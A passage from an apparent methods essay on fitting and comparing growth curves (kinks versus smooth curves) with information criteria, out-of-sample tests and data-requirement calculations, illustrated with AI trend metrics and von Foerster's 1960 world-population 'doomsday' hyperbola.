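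Autocorrelation also complicates the analysis of growth series, because an analyst who treats the errors as independent will usually get an interval that is too narrow. According to its R documentation, the *bentcableAR* package fits bent cables with autocorrelated errors and plots the remaining correlation so users can check it.

### Too few points inside the transition

Only measurements taken during or near the transition carry much information about its width. Those further away determine the two straight lines, and therefore the date at which the lines cross. An analyst can thus estimate the date of a change quite precisely while learning very little about its width. In simulations with 100 to 300 observations, Hillebrand and colleagues estimated the date well but the speed of the transition badly, mainly because a few of the estimated speeds were enormous.

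Ekner and Nejstgaard (2013), in *Parameter identification in the logistic STAR model*, show how such estimates arise. In their models a past value of the series, rather than time, drives the transition, but the logistic function is the same. Once the transition is so fast that hardly any points fall inside it, increasing the speed further barely changes the fit. The software keeps raising the speed estimate for tiny improvements in fit, so the final value depends on the stopping rule. In simulations with 150 observations and a true speed of 1, the average estimate was too high by 0.9 with a loose stopping rule and by about 50 with a very strict one.

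Ekner and Nejstgaard replace the transition speed with a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is an abrupt switch. Estimating w instead of 1/w helps in a similar way, because it puts the kink at zero instead of infinity. The analyst should still fit the kink separately and compare the two fits. When Ekner and Nejstgaard did this for a published smooth-transition model of sunspot numbers, the abrupt version fitted slightly better. For a published model of US male unemployment, the smooth version fitted better, but its sum of squared residuals was only 0.2 percent smaller. The original estimate of the speed in that model was 23, with a standard error of 22.

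A bent cable can also have a range of centre and half-width combinations that fit the data almost equally well. Sonderegger's *bent.cable*, a function in the statistical language R, therefore tries every combination on a grid, which is slow but shows the user the full range of good fits.

Preferring the simpler curve does not solve the problem either. Ekner and Nejstgaard tested BIC, an information criterion that rewards fit and penalises each fitted parameter. BIC never selected the smooth model when the simulated change was abrupt, but when the change was moderately smooth, it selected the abrupt model in 74 percent of simulations with 250 observations. If BIC selects a kink, the smooth model's extra parameter did not improve the fit enough to offset the penalty, which does not show that the change was sudden.

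### Growth rates that never settle

Every curve in this family eventually settles at a constant growth rate, and adding more transitions only delays this. The family therefore excludes the hyperbola, whose growth rate rises without limit. It includes the double exponential only as an extreme case, in which the centre of the transition lies far beyond the data.

In that extreme case, the late growth rate is almost impossible to estimate. Well before c, the growth rate exceeds g1 by about (g2 − g1)·e^((t − c)/w). This expression stays the same if c moves later by one width w and g2 − g1 becomes about 2.7 times as large. The data then show how fast the growth rate is rising but not where it will stop, and the fitted value of g2 mostly reflects whatever limits the analyst or the software imposed. A wide estimated transition therefore does not show that the growth rate will level off. An analyst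 who thinks unending acceleration is possible has to fit the double exponential and the hyperbola separately and compare them with the transition curve.

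## Fitting the curves fairly and ranking them with information criteria

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data more closely, because each extra parameter gives it another way to follow the noise. An information criterion corrects for this by adding a penalty for each fitted parameter to a measure of how poorly the curve fits the data. The curve with the lowest total ranks first. The ranking also depends on decisions the analyst makes before calculating it.

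### The scale of the errors

Least squares picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals, so a few large residuals can outweigh many small ones. In a growth series, the scale determines which residuals are large. Suppose a quantity doubles every year for eight years, from 1 to 256, and then quadruples in each of the next two, so that it has an obvious kink at year 8. The table compares it with a single exponential that quadruples every year from the start.

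| Year | Actual value | Single exponential | Miss in levels | Actual value divided by curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.004 | 1 | 256 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.06 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 48 | 4 |
| 8 | 256 | 256 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 | 1 |

A single exponential fitted in levels looks almost perfect. Its squared errors over all eleven years sum to 0.04 percent of the sum of the squared values, so an analyst who fits in levels sees no need for a kink. But the last three points, all from the second period, determine that fit. On a logarithmic scale, the same curve fits very badly because it starts 256 times too low.

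Noise has the same effect. If a series doubles every year and every measurement is off by 20 percent, the last of eleven points contributes 75 percent of the total squared error in levels and the last three contribute 98 percent, while in logs every point contributes equally.

Logs are therefore the right choice when errors are roughly proportional to the quantity, as they usually are for economic output, computing power and time horizons, and levels are right when errors have the same absolute size throughout. The ECI and pretraining loss need no further logarithm, for the reasons given in the first section. If it is unclear which scale to use, the analyst can plot the residuals on both and choose the scale where their spread stays even.

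Biologists have had a similar dispute about fission yeast. On an ordinary scale, measurements of cell length curve upward and can look like two straight segments with a change of growth rate between them. *Distinguishing between linear and exponential cell growth during the division cycle* replots them on a logarithmic scale, where one exponential fits well and the change point seems unnecessary. But Buchwald and Sveiczer (2006), in *The time-profile of cell growth in fission yeast*, compared the curves with information criteria, which favoured two segments. The logarithmic plot removed the visual evidence for a break but did not settle whether there was one.

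Scores computed on different scales are not comparable, and McLaughlin's *Appropriate Model Selection* lists comparing them as a common mistake. An analyst who needs to compare a fit in logs with a fit in levels can add twice the sum of the ln y values to the log fit's score, which puts both scores on the same scale.

### The same points and the same error model

Every curve has to be fitted to the same data points. In the worked example below, leaving out one typical point would change a curve's score by about 1.3, which is more than the gap between the two leading curves. An analyst can lose a point by accident by fitting one curve to levels and another to yearly growth rates. Each growth rate is calculated from two levels, so there is one fewer growth rate than there are levels.

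The curves also need the same assumptions about errors. If the analyst allows autocorrelated errors only for the straight line, that model can account for a bend in the data as a long run of correlated noise. The comparison then depends on the error assumptions as well as the shape of the trend.

A kink needs extra care because its sum of squares can have several local minima as the break date varies. Software that starts from one guess may stop at a minimum that isn't the lowest, which gives the kink a worse score than its best fit would. It is safer to try every date on a fine grid and refit the two slopes at each.

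### AIC, AICc and BIC for twenty points

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is −2 times the logarithm of the maximised likelihood, plus 2 for each parameter. The likelihood is the probability the fitted curve gives to the observed data. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with constant variance, and one drops a constant that is the same for every curve, the three usual criteria become

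AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k,

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1),

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n.

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the residual sum of squares and k is the number of fitted parameters, including the noise variance. Leaving the variance out of k does not change differences in AIC or BIC, but it distorts AICc.

AIC estimates how well the fitted curve would predict fresh data from the same source. Its penalty of 2 per parameter accounts for two equal effects. A useless parameter lowers the residual sum of squares by one noise variance on average, which makes the fit look better than it is. The error in estimating that parameter also makes predictions of fresh data worse by the same amount. AICc increases the penalty for small samples and is commonly used when there are fewer than about 40 points per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the odds that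 each curve produced the data, if all were equally likely beforehand. Its penalty per parameter is larger than AIC's when there are eight or more points.

Suppose an analyst fits a line, a quadratic and a kink to 20 values of ln y. The line has three parameters (level, slope and variance), the quadratic has four, and the kink has five, including its date. The quadratic's AIC is 20 × ln(5.2/20) + 2 × 4, or −18.9.

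| | Line | Quadratic | Kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual sum of squares | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Parameters | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| n ln(RSS/n) | −13.9 | −26.9 | −27.7 |
| AIC | −7.9 | −18.9 | −17.7 |
| AICc | −6.4 | −16.3 | −13.4 |
| BIC | −4.9 | −15.0 | −12.7 |
| Weight from AIC | 0.3% | 65% | 35% |
| Weight from AICc | 0.6% | 80% | 19% |
| Weight from BIC | 0.5% | 75% | 25% |

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. To turn them into relative weights, the analyst takes each curve's distance Δ above the lowest score, computes e^(−Δ/2), and divides by the sum of these values over all the curves. The quadratic's AIC is 11.1 below the line's and 1.2 below the kink's, so its weight is about 250 times the line's but only 1.8 times the kink's.

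Both bent curves clearly rank above the line, and their AIC scores are close. The kink would have the same AIC as the quadratic if its sum of squares were 4.7 instead of 5.0. That difference is about the squared residual of one typical point, so a single measurement could change which curve ranks first. *AIC model selection and multimodel inference in behavioral ecology* (Burnham, Anderson and Huyvaert, 2010) reviews ways of drawing conclusions from all the models in a set. A forecaster with these results could report both forecasts and their weights.

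*Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* (2006) argues that reading AIC weights as probabilities that each curve is true amounts to strongly favouring complex models before seeing any data. With n data points, AIC's penalty per parameter is ln n − 2 smaller than BIC's, so BIC would give the same weights only if each extra parameter multiplied a curve's prior odds by e^((ln n − 2)/2). This factor is 1.6 with 20 points and nearly 12 with 1,000. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, accept that AIC corresponds to a prior that depends on the sample size and the number of parameters, but they call this prior "savvy". The disagreement matters little with 20 points, but for long series an analyst who wants probabilities should use BIC and state the prior odds.

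### What an estimated break date should cost

The example counts the break date as one parameter. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied whether that is enough. *Structural Break Inference using Information Criteria in Models Estimated by Two Stage Least Squares* (Hall, Osborn and Sakkas, 2013) recounts that Yao (1988) counted each date as one coefficient, while Ninomiya (2005) found that a date should count as three when the mean of a series jumps. Under Ninomiya's count, AIC adds 6 for each date and 2 for every other parameter, a rule that *Change-point model selection via AIC* (Ninomiya, 2014) also derives. *Inference on structural breaks using information criteria* (Hall, Osborn and Sakkas, 2013) counts each date as three parameters for regressions in general. In that paper's simulations, BIC did well with this count, which greatly reduced its tendency to find breaks that were not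 there.

*The Asymptotic Behaviour of the Residual Sum of Squares* (2015), by the same three economists, gives the proof. Moving the break away from its true date shifts points from one segment to the other, which usually worsens the fit but sometimes improves it by luck. The best improvement among later dates averages two noise variances, as does the best among earlier dates. The search keeps the larger of the two, which averages three. An ordinary coefficient improves the fit by an average of one noise variance through luck, so the break date should carry three times the penalty.

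This argument depends on the jump. When the two segments meet at the break, a point close to it has almost the same fitted value on either segment, so moving the date can do little to improve the fit by chance. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, prove that in large samples the date of a continuous kink adds the same AIC penalty as any other parameter, which is 2. They checked the penalties for kinks and jumps in simulations with 100 to 300 points and one true break. Leaving out the variance, the four parameters of a kinked line behaved like 4.1 to 4.5 ordinary ones, and the five parameters of a line with a jump behaved like 6.8 to 8.3, compared with the 7 that theory predicts.

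The next table repeats the 20-point example with different penalties. The first row applies when a date from outside the data, like the 1832 date for small arms in the second section, happens to give the same fit.

| Break date counts as | AIC of kink | Lead of quadratic (AIC) | Weight of kink (AIC) | Lead of quadratic (BIC) | Weight of kink (BIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 parameters | −19.7 | −0.8 | 60% | −0.8 | 60% |
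| 1 parameter | −17.7 | 1.2 | 35% | 2.2 | 25% |
| 3 parameters | −13.7 | 5.2 | 7% | 8.2 | 2% |

Changing the penalty for the kink's date moves the kink from slightly favoured to unlikely. The middle row is correct in principle because the two lines in the example meet. The bottom row is still a useful check, because the theory assumes a large sample and a kink that really exists, and the example has only 20 points. The middle row also applies if an analyst chooses a date from the graph and then treats it as fixed, because the date still came from the data.

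A break that includes a jump needs much stronger evidence. It has the equivalent of eight parameters: two levels, two slopes, the variance, and a date that counts as three. To match the quadratic's AIC in the example, it would have to reduce the residual sum of squares to 3.5, or to 4.3 if the date counted as one parameter.

Setting the penalty for such dates too low produces many false breaks. In one of Nakajima and Ninomiya's simulations, with 100 points and a single discontinuous break, AIC found two or more breaks in 66 percent of runs when the penalty for each break date was 2, but in only 19 percent when it was 6. They also used their criterion to choose between jumps and kinks in the number of new COVID-19 infections in the United Kingdom, and concluded that some of the jumps in an earlier analysis may not exist.

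### Checking whether the curves imitate each other

A criterion always names a winner, even when the data could not possibly separate the candidates. Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*, proposed a check that uses simulated data, where the analyst knows the right answer. For a kink and a quadratic it goes as follows:

1. Fit both curves to the real series and record the difference between their scores.
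2. Take the fitted kink, add random noise of the estimated size at the same dates as the real measurements, and so produce an artificial series.
3. Fit both curves to the artificial series and record the difference in scores.
4. Repeat this a thousand times, then do the same with the fitted quadratic as the source.

The analyst now has two collections of differences, one from series generated with a kink and one from series generated with a smooth curve. If the two hardly overlap, the real difference will clearly belong to one of them, but if they mostly coincide, it will be weak evidence for either shape. Suppose the quadratic scores better in 80 percent of the series that came from a quadratic, but also in 55 percent of those that came from a kink. A better score for the quadratic on the real series then multiplies the odds in its favour by only 80/55, or about 1.5.

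For the 20-point example, one can estimate by hand how closely the two curves overlap, assuming evenly spaced points and a kink at a known date in the middle. Adding the kink to a straight line reduces the sum of squared residuals by 5.0. A quadratic can achieve 94 percent of that reduction, so without noise the squared differences between the two curves would total only 0.3, about the squared error of a single measurement. The true curve would then fit better in about 70 percent of simulated series, compared with 50 percent by chance.

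The check has two versions, which differ in how they set the parameters of the simulated curves. One resamples the real data and refits the curve each time, which is close to the procedure above. The other draws parameters from a wide range chosen in advance. Schultheis and Naidu (2014), in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, compared the two on three similar curves for how memories fade, in 54 combinations of noise, sample size and other settings. The first version rarely did better at selecting the true curve than simply choosing the best fit, and often did worse. The second did better. The first probably did poorly because a flexible curve fitted to the data produces simulated series that resemble the data, whatever the real source was.

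For growth series, this suggests using the check to find out whether a verdict would be informative, not as another way to choose between the curves. The analyst should also repeat it with different noise levels and kink sizes, because the fitted values of both are uncertain.

### Prediction, identification and missing candidates

AIC and BIC can disagree because they are designed for different purposes. AIC is designed to select the fitted curve whose predictions come closest to the process behind the data, even if that curve is too simple or slightly too complicated. BIC is designed to identify the true curve, and will do so given enough data if that curve is among the candidates. AIC doesn't guarantee this, because its chance of including a useless parameter stays fixed however long the series is.

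Nakajima and Ninomiya simulated a flat line that turns upward halfway through the record and used each criterion to select the number of kinks. In the hardest case, with 100 points, the line ended 1.25 noise standard deviations above its start. AIC selected exactly one kink in 49 percent of runs and BIC in 16 percent, mostly because BIC selected none. With 300 points and a rise of 2 standard deviations, BIC was right in 95 percent of runs and AIC in 83 percent, because AIC often added a second kink. In most cases between these extremes, the curves AIC selected were closer to the true curve overall, even though they sometimes had one kink too many.

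So when BIC rejects a kink in a short series, the change may be too small to detect with BIC, and when AIC accepts one, the kink may be spurious. AIC estimates how well a curve would fit fresh data from the same period as the original data. Although AIC seems the more natural choice for forecasting, a low value is therefore evidence that a curve describes the recorded period well, and little evidence about later years. How well the curve predicts later measurements has to be tested separately, because a kink and a quadratic diverge after the recorded period.

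The criteria also rank only the curves the analyst supplies. If the 20-point example had included just the line and the kink, the kink would have received 99 percent of the AIC weight, although a smooth curve fits equally well. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes this two-way comparison for time horizons. The weights also depend on how many similar curves are in the set. If the analyst added a double exponential and a hyperbola that fitted as well as the quadratic, the kink's AIC weight would fall from 35 to 15 percent without any new evidence against it. To correct for this, the analyst can give each family, sudden or smooth, a fixed share of the prior probability and divide that share among its members.

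The top-ranked curve can still fit badly, because the ranking only compares the candidates with each other. The analyst still has to check its residuals for long runs on one side of zero, which would also reveal a wrong error model. Autocorrelated errors distort the ranking most, because the formulas treat every point as independent. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, twenty points carry about as much information on a slow trend as seven independent ones. In the example, the quadratic's lead over the line would then shrink from 11.1 to roughly 2.4, and the analyst could no longer be confident even that growth had sped up.

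## Testing the curves on data they were not fitted to

The most direct way to test how well a curve predicts is to fit it to all but the end of the record, then compare its forecast with the measurements left out. This out-of-sample test needs no separate penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that fits the noise in the earlier data will usually forecast worse.

### The expanding-window test

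A single hidden stretch gives each curve only one trial, and luck can decide it. The expanding-window test repeats the trial from many cutoff dates:

1. Choose the smallest training set, with more points than the most flexible curve has parameters.
2. Choose the forecast horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecasts have to reach.
3. Fit every curve to the training set, forecast the later measurements within the horizon, and record each error as the logarithm of the forecast minus the logarithm of the measurement.
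4. Add the next measurement to the training set, refit every curve (including any break date), and repeat until the record runs out.
5. Square each curve's errors, average them and take the square root. The curve with the lowest result ranks first.
6. Leave out one measurement at a time, repeat the ranking, and see whether the first place changes.

Because step 3 uses logarithms, a forecast that is double the true value counts the same as one that is half the true value. With raw values, the last few measurements would dominate the average, just as they dominate a fit to raw values.

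*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) suggests that the smallest training set should have at least two or three times as many points as parameters. AI data series are often too short for that. Epoch AI, which compared eight curves this way, settled for at least four or five points per curve. It calculated errors at five horizons, from the next model release to a year ahead, but decided beforehand that six months would be the main one. An analyst who picks the horizon after seeing the results can often find one at which a favourite curve ranks first.

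For step 6, Epoch AI treats a curve as tied with the leader if it overtakes the leader in at least 5 percent of the repetitions. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. That caution is justified because forecasts from neighbouring cutoffs cover mostly the same months. Two years of hidden data contain only four separate half-years, however many cutoffs the analyst uses.

### Withholding points at random

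Ordinary cross-validation withholds random points from the record. In a time series, this makes flexible curves look more accurate than they are, because most of the withheld points have neighbours on both sides and the curve only has to pass between them. Neighbouring errors also tend to be alike, so a curve that bends to follow a chance run of high values will predict a withheld point in the same run very well.

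For example, a series without noise might double once a year for six years and then twice a year for six more, giving 13 yearly measurements. If an analyst withholds each point in turn and fits a quadratic to the logarithms of the rest, the typical error in predicting the withheld point is a third of a doubling, or about 26 percent. But a quadratic fitted to all 13 points is 2.4 times too high two years after the last measurement and 16 times too high after five. Withholding points at random hides this because it almost never tests the curve beyond the data it was fitted to. It also helps the kinked line, which can use measurements from after the break to predict points from before it.

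### Sudden breaks and the timing of errors

A kinked line can't predict a kink that hasn't happened yet, so it forecasts badly until the training set extends well past the kink. The next table applies the expanding-window test to the same series, with forecasts two years ahead. The analyst accepts a kink only when three measurements lie beyond it, and until then fits one straight line to all the training data.

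| Years from kink to cutoff | Kinked line: forecast ÷ actual | Quadratic: forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.02 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.44 |

The quadratic starts to bend once the data include one fast year, so its errors are smaller at first. It is nearly right three years after the kink, but only by coincidence. It then overshoots by more each year because it extrapolates a single change in rate into a continuing rise.

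The quadratic's error averages 1.15 doublings over all seven cutoffs and the kinked line's averages 1.53, so the test ranks the wrong curve first. The kinked line's average error becomes the lower one only when the cutoffs reach nine years past the kink, although its forecasts have been perfect since the third. The errors are therefore worth plotting cutoff by cutoff as well as averaging, because the average hides the most useful evidence if one curve's errors all come from a short period and the other's keep growing.

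If growth accelerates smoothly, the kinked line's forecasts are too low at nearly every cutoff because it always extends the latest rate, but its errors stay finite. A hyperbola that reaches infinity within the forecast horizon has an infinite error, and one such forecast is enough to give it the worst average error. If growth settles down, a long horizon therefore penalizes hyperbolas heavily, while a short one may not reveal their failure.

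### The population forecast of 1960

The world population hyperbola from the second section went wrong about nineteen years before the population totals showed it. Von Foerster and his colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published it in *Science* in 1960. They fitted 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, with

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

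where t is the calendar year. Their curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, with a stated uncertainty of 5.5 years either way. The exact day was von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, interviewed.

The three had made a rough expanding-window check. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence available at the time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. All three cutoffs fall in a period when population growth was speeding up over the long run, so the check couldn't show how well the curve would predict if growth stopped speeding up.

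The curve's value for the start of 2000 is 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − 2000)^0.99, or 6.9 billion. The table compares the curve with current United Nations estimates, which StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reproduces. Populations are for 1 January and growth rates are for the whole year. The last column gives the year in which a hyperbola with the same exponent would reach infinity if it matched the actual growth rate at the time.

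| Year | Curve (billions) | UN (billions) | Error of curve | Curve's growth rate | Actual growth rate | Implied year of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 2.99 | −7% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2023 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.66 | −10% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2018 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.03 | −11% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2030 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.41 | −10% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 2035 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.28 | −5% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2046 |
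| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.13 | +12% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 2073 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.98 | +56% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 2088 |

Growth had peaked at 2.28 percent in 1963, with a lower peak of 2.09 percent in 1968, and from 1975 it was below the curve's rate every year. But population had started above the curve and pulled further ahead during the fast-growing 1960s, so it did not fall below the curve until the beginning of 1994. World Bank totals in FRED's *Population, Total for World* (2026) put the crossing within about a year of that date. Even then, the curve's error was small, and it did not reach 14 percent, twice the typical error of the 1960 fit, until 2001.

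People who followed the forecast mostly compared totals. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. The total was indeed ahead in 1987, at 7 percent above the curve, but population grew by 1.8 percent that year and the curve required 2.5 percent. If a hyperbola is right, the implied date in the last column of the table should stay the same as new data arrive. It moved from 2018 to 2035 during the 1970s, which would have given an earlier warning.

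The slowdown was harder to see at the time than it is now. According to the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the UN's yearbooks changed their estimate of the 1950 population 17 times between 1951 and 1996. A strict out-of-sample test would use the figures available at each cutoff, because later revisions contain information that forecasters didn't have at the time.

Simpler forecasts did better. By today's figures, world population grew by about 1.9 percent a year in the 1950s. An exponential that continued at that rate from 1960 would have been 1 percent too low in 1975, 5 percent too high in 2000 and 11 percent too high in 2010. The United Nations' *World Population Totals for 1980* lists the organisation's past projections. The UN's 1957 revision was off by 5 percent for 1980 and 2 percent for 2000, while the hyperbola was off by 10 and 14 percent at the same mid-year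 dates. But the UN's 1951 and 1954 projections for 1980 were 26 and 18 percent too low, worse than the hyperbola.

UN demographers forecast births and deaths instead of extending a curve through population totals. The National Research Council adds that world projections benefit because most people alive today will still be alive in three decades and because errors for individual countries partly cancel. The hyperbola was based on the idea that larger populations cooperate better and so grow faster. It did not account for people choosing to have fewer children, which, as Cohen told Gibbs, is what happened. No test on the data up to 1958 could have revealed this, but a forecaster who considered births separately from deaths might have allowed for it.

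### Forecasts that allow for future breaks

A piecewise exponential has the opposite weakness at long range, because it includes no breaks after the last one in the data. To forecast far ahead, the analyst has to assume how often new breaks will occur and how large they will be.

Suppose the current rate is g doublings a year, breaks arrive at random at an average of λ per year, and each adds Δ to the rate. A break that arrives early in the forecast period has longer to act than one that arrives late, and on average each acts for half the period. The expected number of doublings after h years is then

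gh + λΔh²/2.

This is a quadratic on the logarithmic scale. If an analyst allows for further upward breaks, the central forecast accelerates smoothly, even though each possible future is made up of straight segments.

The made-up series behind the table of two-year forecasts had one break in twelve years, which added one doubling a year. If λ is 1/12 and Δ is 1, future breaks raise the central forecast by only 12 percent after two years, but about 18-fold after ten. There is a 43 percent chance of no break in those ten years, and the standard deviation is about five doublings, a factor of almost 40. A single break doesn't show that the next one will be upward, and it gives only a very rough estimate of λ. The usual 95 percent interval runs from one break every two years to one every 470.

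*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) estimates such quantities from the size and spacing of past breaks. For US Treasury bill rates, its forecasts, which allowed for new breaks, were more accurate than those from methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons. Those rates had several past breaks to estimate from, but for a growth series with only one or two, λ and Δ are mostly assumptions, which a forecaster should state.

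### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann prove that keeping some of the data from before a break can give more accurate forecasts. Discarding all of it removes the bias from the old growth rate but may leave too few measurements to estimate the new one well. The case for keeping some older data is stronger if the break is small, if few measurements have arrived since, or if the data have become noisier.

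The trade-off is easy to calculate for an average of yearly growth rates with independent errors. Let n be the number of years since the break, σ the standard deviation of the yearly noise and d the change in the growth rate. With m older years included, the expected squared error of the estimated new rate is

[dm/(m + n)]² + σ²/(m + n).

The first term is the bias and the second is the noise. Including older years can help only if d² is less than σ²(1 + 1/n), which roughly means the change must be smaller than ordinary year-to-year variation.

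Suppose annual growth rises from 2 to 3 percent, the yearly noise is 2 percentage points, and four years have passed since the change. An estimate of the new growth rate from those four years alone will typically be off by 1.0 point. Adding four older years lowers this error to 0.87, and adding twenty still lowers it, to 0.93. If growth had risen by 3 points, adding any older years would make the estimate worse.

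In practice the analyst knows neither the date nor the size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 to 200 observations, with breaks that varied in date and size, and compared several ways of choosing the estimation window, the stretch of data used for fitting. When there was no break, using all the data worked best, but the alternatives raised squared error by at most 2 or 3 percent. After a large break, it worked well to estimate the date first, then either use only later data or choose the window by an out-of-sample test. After one kind of small break, the best methods averaged forecasts from many windows without estimating the date.

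Errors in the estimated break date explain much of this. With 100 observations and a small break after the 25th, the estimated date averaged 16. For a large break at the same point, it averaged 24. Even a large break was hard to date if it came late. When the true date was 75, the estimate averaged 62.

These simulations cover one-step-ahead forecasts of series that fluctuate around a stable average, so they are more useful for estimating the current growth rate than for judging whether it will keep rising.

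Pesaran and Timmermann warn that a long test period favours methods that did well early on, while a short one leaves the ranking to chance. They tested on the last quarter of the sample.

### Averaging when the tests do not decide

If two curves have similar errors out of sample, a forecaster can average their forecasts. Pesaran and Timmermann describe two common choices of weights, which are equal weights and weights inversely proportional to each forecast's mean squared error. They report that equal weights are generally difficult to beat. Estimated weights are uncertain and carry over any peculiarity of the test period. In the table of two-year forecasts above, inverse weighting would give the quadratic 64 percent of the weight, even though the series has a kink.

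One method in their simulations clearly failed in this way. It estimated the break date, then weighted forecasts from all windows starting on or before that date by their past accuracy. When the break changed the relationship itself, this method did distinctly worse than the others because it averaged over too many windows that consisted largely of old data.

The average of several growth forecasts depends on whether it is taken in levels or on the logarithmic scale. In the first section's made-up example, the kinked line reached 4,096 three years after the last measurement and the smooth curve reached about 33,000. With equal weights, their average is about 18,500 in levels and about 11,600 on the logarithmic scale. The logarithmic average is usually the better summary, since the average in levels mostly reflects the higher forecast. Neither works if one of the curves is a hyperbola that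 has already reached infinity, because even a weight of 1 percent makes the average infinite. A weighted median still works if the curves with finite forecasts have more than half the weight.

Averaging the two forecasts also hides how much they disagree. The average, 11,600, is almost three times the kinked line's forecast of 4,096 and about a third of the smooth curve's forecast of 33,000, so it will be badly wrong if either is right. Publishing both forecasts with their weights, say 50 percent each, is more informative. A reader who thinks a kink is more likely can then change the weights without redoing the analysis.

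## How much data it takes to tell a kink from a curve

When neither an information criterion nor a forecasting test can tell a kink from a smooth curve, the record may be too short or too noisy. Analysts can work out beforehand how much data they will need. Telling a kink in the middle of the record from a smooth curve takes about 16 times as many measurements as detecting that growth sped up at all.

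### How closely a quadratic can copy a kink

Suppose a record runs from time −L to time L, and the growth rate rises by D at time 0. Measured in doublings (the logarithm to base 2), the level is

a + bt + D × max(t, 0).

The last term equals Dt/2 + D|t|/2. The first part is a straight line, which both a line and a quadratic can reproduce exactly, so only the second part matters for the comparison. That part is a V with its point at the kink. With x = t/L, the V is (DL/2)|x|, where x runs from −1 to 1.

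If the measurements are spread evenly, the average of |x| is 1/2, and the averages of x², |x|³ and x⁴ are 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The best straight line through the V is flat and passes through its mean. Its mean squared miss is therefore the variance of |x|,

1/3 − (1/2)² = 1/12,

and its typical (root mean square) miss is (DL/2) × √(1/12) = 0.144DL.

The best quadratic has the form u + vx². Least squares sets v to the covariance of |x| and x², divided by the variance of x²:

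v = (1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3) / (1/5 − (1/3)²) = (1/12) / (4/45) = 15/16.

The quadratic reduces the squared miss by v times the covariance, or 15/16 × 1/12. That leaves 1/16 of 1/12, which is 1/192, so the typical miss is (DL/2) × √(1/192) = 0.036DL. The squared miss is 1/16 of the line's, whatever the size of the kink or the length of the record.

Conversely, if growth had really followed a quadratic, a line with a kink in the middle of the record would also account for 15/16 of the sum of squared deviations from the best-fit straight line.

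### From a miss to a number of points

Suppose the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, with 18 months of data on each side of the change. The growth rate rises from 1/7 to 1/4 of a doubling per month, so D is 0.107 and DL is 1.93 doublings. Suppose also that the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so a typical value is off by a factor of about 1.4. This standard deviation is not estimated from any real series.

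Each residual from the wrong curve combines the noise with the miss, which is the gap between that curve and the true one. This raises the average squared residual by the squared miss. Each point therefore adds (miss/noise)² to the true curve's expected AIC lead, before the penalty for parameters. A lead of 6 corresponds to relative weights of e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1.

| | Kink against best line | Kink against best quadratic |
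|---|---|---|
| Typical miss (doublings) | 0.278 | 0.0696 |
| Expected AIC lead per point | (0.278/0.5)² = 0.31 | (0.0696/0.5)² = 0.0194 |
| Points for a lead of 6 | 6/0.31 = 19 | 6/0.0194 = 310 |

Nineteen points in 36 months is about one every two months. Three hundred and ten is almost nine a month.

Penalties for extra parameters raise both numbers. A kink with an estimated date has two more parameters than the line and one more than the quadratic. Each extra parameter carries an average net penalty of 1, so telling the kink from the line takes about 26 data points, and telling it from the quadratic takes about 360.

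An expected lead is also only an average, so the wrong model can still fit a particular series better. With 310 points and a known break date, the quadratic would fit better than the true kink in about one series in nine. With 19 points, the kink would fit better in 62 percent of series, which is not much better than chance.

In other cases, telling a kink from the quadratic takes 4,608 × (noise/DL)² points. Halving the noise cuts the number from 310 to 77. If the doubling time falls to 3.5 months instead of 4, the number drops from 310 to about 174. Timing also matters, because the two curves are furthest apart at the kink, where the quadratic is 13 percent too high, and agree almost exactly at four other dates. The best possible timing puts three-eighths of the points at the kink, and would still require about 103 points instead of 310.

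All these numbers are for independent errors. If errors are autocorrelated, taking more measurements within the same 36 months adds little. Extra measurements also don't correct a distortion in the measure itself, such as the range of task lengths in which Fithian found hardly any rise in difficulty.

### What waiting adds

Waiting helps more than the extra points alone would suggest. Let T be the length of the record and p the share of it that lies before the kink. The line's mean squared miss is then

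D²T²p³(1 − p)³/3,

and the fraction of this that a quadratic cannot remove is

1 − (15/4)p(1 − p).

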